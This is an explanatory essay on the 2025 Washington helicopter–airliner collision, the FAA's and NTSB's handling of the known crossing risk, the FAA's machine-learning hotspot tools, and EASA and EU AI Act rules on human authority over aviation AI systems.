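Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the crews would have had more time if the helicopter had been broadcasting its position and the jet had been able to receive it. The jet's missing receiver mattered more, because FAA ground stations could have relayed the helicopter's radar position to a jet that had one.

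### What the records contained

In its preliminary report, the NTSB counted 15,214 "close proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. Defense News' *Safety board calls to end helo flights on route of fatal DC crash* (2025) quotes the definition of an event, which is two aircraft coming within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically at the same time. There were 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period, so there was about one event for every 62 take-offs and landings, or 13 a day.

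Most of these events were not near-collisions. With visual separation, a helicopter may legally pass much closer than a mile, and the count covers the whole area around the airport, not just the place where Route 4 meets the approach to runway 33. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in 85 of the events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. These closer encounters are more worrying, and they happened about once every two weeks.

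From 2011 to 2024, helicopters near the airport triggered at least one resolution advisory a month from airliners' collision avoidance systems, according to The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025). In more than half of these encounters, the helicopter may have been above its route's altitude limit. But at the crossing where the accident happened, landing aircraft are already below the 900-foot limit for these advisories, so an analyst who ranked locations by advisories would have found few or none there, however dangerous it was.

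Voluntary reports gave a much weaker signal. In one national database, investigators found only 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport from 1988 to 2024, fewer than one a year. Pilots may not report encounters they consider normal, so anyone relying on those reports would have had little idea how often aircraft came close to each other.

### Proposals that went nowhere

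Some staff had identified the crossing as dangerous long before anyone compiled these totals. The NTSB's report describes several warnings and requests:

| Date | Warning or proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | After a near-collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet, a group of tower controllers proposes moving Route 4 east, over a motorway | One member says the tower manager received the proposal, but knows of no reply |
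| 2022–2023 | The group asks the FAA to mark three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the crossing | The FAA's charting office makes other changes but leaves out the hotspots |
| May 2023 | The regional approach control facility asks to reduce arrivals on the main runway from 36 to 32 an hour in good weather | District managers call the request "too political", according to the tower's operations manager |
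| June 2023 | FAA evaluators see helicopters flying close to and beneath arriving aircraft, often without controllers warning either crew | The FAA records the finding in a memo |

The evidence for the 2013 proposal is weaker than it may appear in the table. It comes from members' recollections after the accident, and the NTSB could not obtain any documents about requests to move the route or replies to them. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or to keep the government running in an emergency.

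The hotspot request is better established, because the head of the charting office confirmed receiving a request for several changes in 2023. The controllers had chosen the three places, including the crossing, using reports from ARIA, an automated FAA tool that searches radar and other tracking data for risky encounters. The NTSB's description of ARIA does not mention machine learning. The office left the hotspots off the chart because FAA rules used that term only for places on the ground. This objection was to the label and did not address the controllers' concern about collisions.

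### Who could have restricted the route

Controllers could protect each crossing by telling a helicopter to wait north or south of it until the jet had landed, and they often did. One Army pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times, and each time the tower told him to wait. But no rule required this. Controllers had to decide each time, often while busy, and a former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots to keep clear by eye "99% of the time".

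The tower manager wrote local procedures and could apparently have required helicopters to wait whenever runway 33 was in use. The manager could also propose a new route, but only an FAA regional director could approve it. That director had to review the helicopter charts every year, but the FAA could not provide records of any of these reviews for Washington.

Even a completed review might have missed the problem. In its order, the FAA told directors to check the charts' "accuracy and continued utility", and its design criteria did not require routes to keep helicopters clear of runway approaches. A director could have left the route unchanged after finding that pilots still needed it and the chart was accurate.

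The Army could have told its own crews to stay off Route 4 when runway 33 was in use. Coast Guard crews commonly avoided the nearby routes when arrivals were using the main runway and runway 33, and many medical and police operators prohibited flying beneath an aircraft on final approach. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that the 200-foot limit kept them clear of airliners. Airline crews could refuse runway 33, as the crew ahead of the accident jet had done, but their approach charts did not show the helicopter routes.

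FlightGlobal reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy criticised the FAA for failing over years to recognise and address the risk. Some FAA staff had recognised it, but the people who raised the problem could not change the route, and those who could had no deadline for replying. The route would stay where it was unless someone decided to move it, which meant negotiating with security agencies and possibly sending helicopter noise over other neighbourhoods.

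### Six weeks after the accident

The FAA restricted the airspace around the airport immediately after the collision. On 21 February 2025, it cut the good-weather arrival rate on the main runway from 36 to 30 an hour, which was lower than the rate the approach facility had requested in 2023.

On 11 March, the NTSB urged the FAA to ban helicopters from the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use in either direction. Three days later, the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts. It also stopped aircraft from using the airport's two shorter runways during the few helicopter flights it still allowed nearby. The NTSB judged that these measures went further than it had asked.

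The FAA removed the section 44 days after the accident. Controllers remember proposing to move it about 12 years earlier. Removing it could not prevent conflicts elsewhere around the airport. On 1 May 2025, a Black Hawk landing at the Pentagon and an airliner came closer than the rules allowed, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*.

### Searching for similar places

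In April 2025 the FAA said it was using machine learning and language models to search incident reports and other data for places where helicopters and airliners might conflict. Such software can use flight tracks to measure how close each pair of aircraft came and look for places with unusually many close encounters for the amount of traffic. It can also group written reports of the same problem, even when pilots describe it in different words. The US Department of Transportation says these methods can find patterns across millions of safety reports, accounts of close calls and maintenance logs, a scale at which human analysts could not find them.

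The places the FAA identified included the Las Vegas airport, where tour helicopters fly near airliners. The agency changed how controllers handled the helicopters and reported that onboard collision alerts fell by about 30% in three weeks. The analysis led to action, but the figure is weak evidence that the change worked. If the airport normally had 20 alerts in three weeks (an invented number), a fall to 14 could easily be due to chance. Alerts also tend to fall at an airport that analysts pick because it has many, even if nobody changes anything.

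The FAA's larger project uses Foundry, a data analysis platform from the software company Palantir. In 2021 Palantir announced a contract worth up to $18.4 million to help FAA engineers monitor aircraft safety, including the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service. Politico's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026) reports that the agency is now deploying a new Palantir tool to predict problems with take-offs and landings, and that extra funding has sped up the work. Palantir and the company that now builds SMART also competed for a separate air traffic management tool, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, Thales Among Companies Competing on FAA AI Tool* (2026).

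Foundry looks for patterns that develop over weeks or months, so nobody has to respond within seconds. Newswav's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* says that Foundry could not have prevented the LaGuardia collision, which resulted from several failures on one night. The Washington crossing is a fairer test because the same conflict could recur there whenever runway 33 was in use. After an FAA demonstration, Homendy called Foundry impressive at identifying live hotspots, according to FOD News. A demonstration does not show how many hotspots Foundry misses, or how many of those it finds are harmless.

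People still have to review the results. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chair, warned against relying too heavily on AI and said human involvement in the analysis would be essential for now. The FAA does not seem to have published who must respond to a Foundry hotspot, how quickly, or whether they must explain a decision to do nothing. It does not seem to have named any route or procedure it changed because of Foundry.

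### A better forecast or a duty to decide

There is a reasonable case that better analysis would have prevented the accident. The FAA, the Army and the airlines each had part of the evidence, but the NTSB found that they did not share or analyse it effectively. A ranking that put the crossing among the most dangerous in the country would have been harder to dismiss than a request from a few controllers. It might also have corrected the Army pilots' belief that the altitude limit protected them.

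The missing element was more likely a duty to decide than a more accurate model. The controllers' hotspot was in the right place. With a more accurate model, the same charting office would have received a better-supported request for a label that its rules did not allow. The FAA closed the crossing within weeks of the accident, without needing a new forecast of where the aircraft would meet.

The missing annual reviews show that a formal duty alone would not have been enough. An effective duty would have to name someone with the power to restrict the route, set a deadline, and require a written answer about collision risk that an outside body could check. The NTSB has recommended parts of this, including proof that the annual reviews take place and new design criteria that keep helicopter routes clear of approaches.

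Hindsight makes both explanations look stronger than they are. Investigators compiled the 15,214 encounters after they knew which airport to examine, whereas an analyst in 2023 would have had to compare that airport with every other busy one. The controllers also marked two other hotspots, which nobody now cites as proof of their foresight. The FAA could test Foundry more fairly by giving it only data from before the accident and checking how high it ranks the crossing among others nationwide.

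The argument for a duty to decide has a similar weakness, because a manager required to decide in 2023 might have kept the route. It had been on the charts since 1986 without a fatal collision at the crossing, and security agencies apparently wanted it. The FAA acted quickly in 2025, but only after 67 people had died, so its response doesn't show what it would have done earlier.

Even without hindsight, though, the cost-loss rule supports making helicopters wait. Suppose a wait of a few minutes costs $500 and a collision kills 67 people, with each life valued at $10 million, as in the lightning example. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 1.3 million per crossing. If one helicopter a day had crossed in front of landing traffic without waiting since 1986, there would have been about 14,000 crossings. Even with no collisions, the true risk could have been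 as high as 1 in 4,700 per crossing, nearly 300 times the threshold.

The clean record therefore could not show that the crossing was safe enough to rely on pilots' eyesight. On that basis, a manager could have required helicopters to wait in 2023, without predicting an accident or closing the route. Closing the route would have been harder to justify because the downside depended on what the security agencies would lose.

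## What European aviation rules ask of the person overseeing a machine-learning system

The controllers at Washington had marked the right crossing, but no rule required anyone to act on their request. European regulators are now drafting rules for aviation software that uses machine learning, including what its users must be able to understand and overrule. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main guidance as a concept paper in March 2024. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection, traffic flow management, runway incursion detection and wildlife detection among the uses EASA has in mind. TCAS II and today's conflict alerts fall outside the guidance because they follow fixed rules.

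### Who decides and who acts

EASA sorts systems into levels by how the software and its user share *authority*, which it defines as the "ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member". The 2024 paper describes Levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for software that works in the background.

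| Level | What the software does | Test that separates it from the level below | User's authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information | – | – | – |
| 1A | Gives the user information, including predictions | A person uses it directly | Full | – |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a course of action | It supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
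| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | It acts automatically | Full | Continuing an automatic landing unless the pilot goes around |
| 2B | Shares tasks and some decisions with the user | It takes over some authority, and the division of tasks can change in real time | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | The user can override it only when safety requires, after an alert | Limited | A drone fleet with one human supervisor |
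| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | No user is involved | None | – |

A system's level reflects the most it can do and stays the same even if the user switches some functions off. If the designers are unsure which level applies, they should assume the higher one.

EASA's levels do not measure how much time the user has or whether the law allows the user to refuse. TCAS II is an example of the second problem. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, so by EASA's tests TCAS II would be below Level 2, where software starts to act by itself. But pilots normally have to obey its climb and descend instructions, so they lack the full authority that Level 1 assumes. EASA does not have to classify TCAS II, but a neural-network version of ACAS X for airliners would raise the same question.

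### What designers have to settle about people

Under the 2024 guidance, an organisation seeking approval for a system must identify everyone who will use it, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training. It then writes a *concept of operations*, which describes how people will use the system in realistic situations, including when the software performs badly. Users' representatives should take part from planning to approval. The US controllers' union says it was not involved in SMART in this way.

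The concept of operations also divides the tasks between the user and the software. Either can have a given task, but not both at once. In one of EASA's examples, the software controls an aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot controls its attitude and does not touch the throttles. The designers fix this division in advance at Level 2A, but it can change during the flight at Level 2B, which requires the user and the software to keep exchanging information.

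Explanations must suit the person who receives them. An engineer or accident investigator may need to know how the model works internally, while a pilot or controller needs only enough to anticipate and understand what the system does. EASA includes "with appropriate timing" in its definition of explainability and, in its human-factors objectives, asks designers to consider how urgent the situation is.

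Waller lists adapting training to AI among EASA's objectives, along with the risk that people lose skills they no longer practise.

Operators also have to keep assessing a system's safety after it enters service, using operational data and incident reports. EASA wants systems to record the data this requires. For a go-around predictor, the system would have to record who started each go-around.

### What the guidance says about time and disagreement

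Disagreement is easiest to resolve at Level 2A, where the user's decision prevails. EASA says a pilot could go around "despite the decision from the AI-based system to proceed with an autoland". All Level 2 users must have "full oversight and override capability" at any time. In its human-factors objectives for Level 2B, EASA asks for software that can respond when the user rejects a proposal, and that can alert and assist a user who is making a poor decision under time pressure.

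None of these provisions specifies how many seconds users must have to respond, or what share of the software's errors they must be able to catch. They also don't require anyone to answer a warning by a deadline or give reasons for rejecting it. This is partly because the guidance covers how systems are approved, while other aviation rules determine who may stop a flight or close a route. A manager could therefore ignore a report of a dangerous helicopter crossing even if the software that produced it met all of these provisions.

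### The levels applied to Munich and SMART

EASA does not seem to have classified either system, so the levels given here are an interpretation of its tests. The Munich go-around predictor appears to be Level 1A, because it shows the controller a prediction and leaves her to work out what to do. If it also advised her to hold the departing aircraft, it would be Level 1B. If the software switched on a red stop bar to hold the aircraft, and the controller could switch it off, it would be at least Level 2A.

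SMART appears to be Level 1B, assuming that it uses machine learning. Its congestion forecasts alone would be Level 1A, but it also recommends changes to flights, and the highest level applies. European rules do not cover the FAA's use of SMART, but they would still be useful. If the FAA followed them, it would have to describe the responsibilities of all three offices that handle a recommendation, and say what each does if the forecast is poor or the data stop arriving.

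The two systems are only one sublevel apart, although the Munich controller may have 35 seconds before the take-off clearance and SMART's users may have hours. The levels show only that people make the decisions in both cases.

### What is law and what is still a proposal

The 2024 concept paper is not binding, and EASA writes that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". EASA may still apply parts of it when it considers a particular design. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said that certification projects were already using its first two concept papers through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not adequately cover.

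EASA published its formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems that keep learning in service or whose failure could be catastrophic. Consultation ran until February 2026, and EASA planned a second proposal that year to fit the specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. According to its terms of reference for this work, EASA may amend regulations including those on air traffic management, controller licensing and aerodromes.

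EASA also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds Level 3 and more types of AI, and EASA asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA still described both documents as proposals in its paper for the September conference, and it does not seem to have adopted final specifications since then.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to aviation mainly through aviation law. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements apply only indirectly to AI safety components that aviation law already covers. Article 108 changes the main EU aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it makes rules for such components, including those in aircraft and air traffic management. The Act therefore determines much of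 what EASA has to write, but a controller cannot yet rely on its human-oversight article as an aviation rule.

That article, Article 14, requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It sets no response time. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty comes closer to what was missing at Washington, but Article 26 is in Section 3 of the chapter, and Article 108 refers only to Section 2. Aviation regulators would have to add such a duty themselves or rely on the powers that existing rules give to pilots, controllers and managers.

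### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is not binding either. It mainly distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed while in use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing, and does not divide systems into levels of shared authority. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and build on its existing certification methods. EASA's 2024 guidance is similarly cautious, covering only models that stay fixed after approval.

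The two agencies differ more in how they describe the software. EASA uses the terms "human-AI teaming" and "shared situation awareness", although it notes that software does not literally have awareness. The FAA warns against personifying AI and wants people to treat it as a tool. The FAA's wording makes it harder to blame the software when something goes wrong, but designers can use EASA's levels to ask more detailed questions about who does what.

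US law has a more direct rule on response time for airliner cockpits, although it does not mention AI. Section 25.1322 of the federal regulations sorts alerts by how soon the crew must respond. A *warning* requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, while a *caution* requires immediate awareness and a later response. An *advisory* requires awareness and may require a later response. Designers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. Europe has an equivalent standard. A similar scheme for towers would separate the 4-mile go-around prediction from a forecast of next month's congestion, whereas EASA's AI levels do not.

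### A right to override with seconds left

A right to override software may mean little to someone who has only seconds to use it. The problem is worse at Level 2 than at Level 1, because the software may carry out a bad decision before the controller responds. At Level 1, a controller who responds too late loses the benefit of a good warning, but a bad warning does no harm if she ignores it.

Suppose a more automated version of the Munich system sent the go-around order itself unless the controller cancelled it within 5 seconds. Checking and cancelling takes her 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds (the times are invented and assumed to be normally distributed). She would finish in time in about 31% of cases. At a precision of 87%, 13 of every 100 orders would be wrong, and she would stop about 4 of them, even if she recognised every error. With 10 seconds to cancel,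 she would stop nearly all 13. Because both designs have a cancel button, both would pass a checklist that required only a way to override the software.

Research on oversight outside aviation supports the objection. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have enough power over its effects, adequate access to the facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A controller whose cancellation usually comes too late lacks enough power over the system's effects. The EU's data protection supervisor says people often wrongly assume that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override a system (EDPS, 2025).

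This also creates a problem of accountability. EASA says that the user remains accountable at Level 2 and that AI at this level does not change current practice. But it would be unfair to hold a controller responsible for the decision of software she could not have stopped in time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* similarly implies that a well-intentioned person who lacks effective oversight is not morally responsible for the result.

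EASA's main protection is to limit where designers may use machine learning. It assigns software an assurance level according to how serious a failure would be, and initially will not accept machine learning in components at the most critical levels. This limits the damage when an override comes too late, but it doesn't make overrides more useful in the systems where machine learning is still allowed. Those systems could still cause lesser harms, such as an unnecessary go-around.

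EASA's 2026 paper says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A regulator could test this by having controllers work simulated traffic without knowing when the software would make a mistake, and requiring the designers to report how many mistakes the controllers stopped in time.

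If people fail such a test, EASA's instruction to assume the higher level in case of doubt matters, because designers could otherwise add a cancel button that hardly anyone can use in time and claim the system is only Level 2. Treating it as Level 3 would be more honest, but EASA has not finished its rules for that level. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposed third issue, describes two substitutes for continuous human oversight. A remote person could step in after an alert, or an independent system could monitor the first one. The remote person may also have too little time, and the second system is a useful check only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

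Designers can also choose automatic actions that do little harm when the software is wrong. If a stop bar wrongly holds a departing aircraft, the delay is short, because the controller can release the aircraft once she has checked the traffic. An automatic order that wrongly sends a landing aircraft around forces it to make a second approach, and she cannot undo the order once the aircraft has climbed away.
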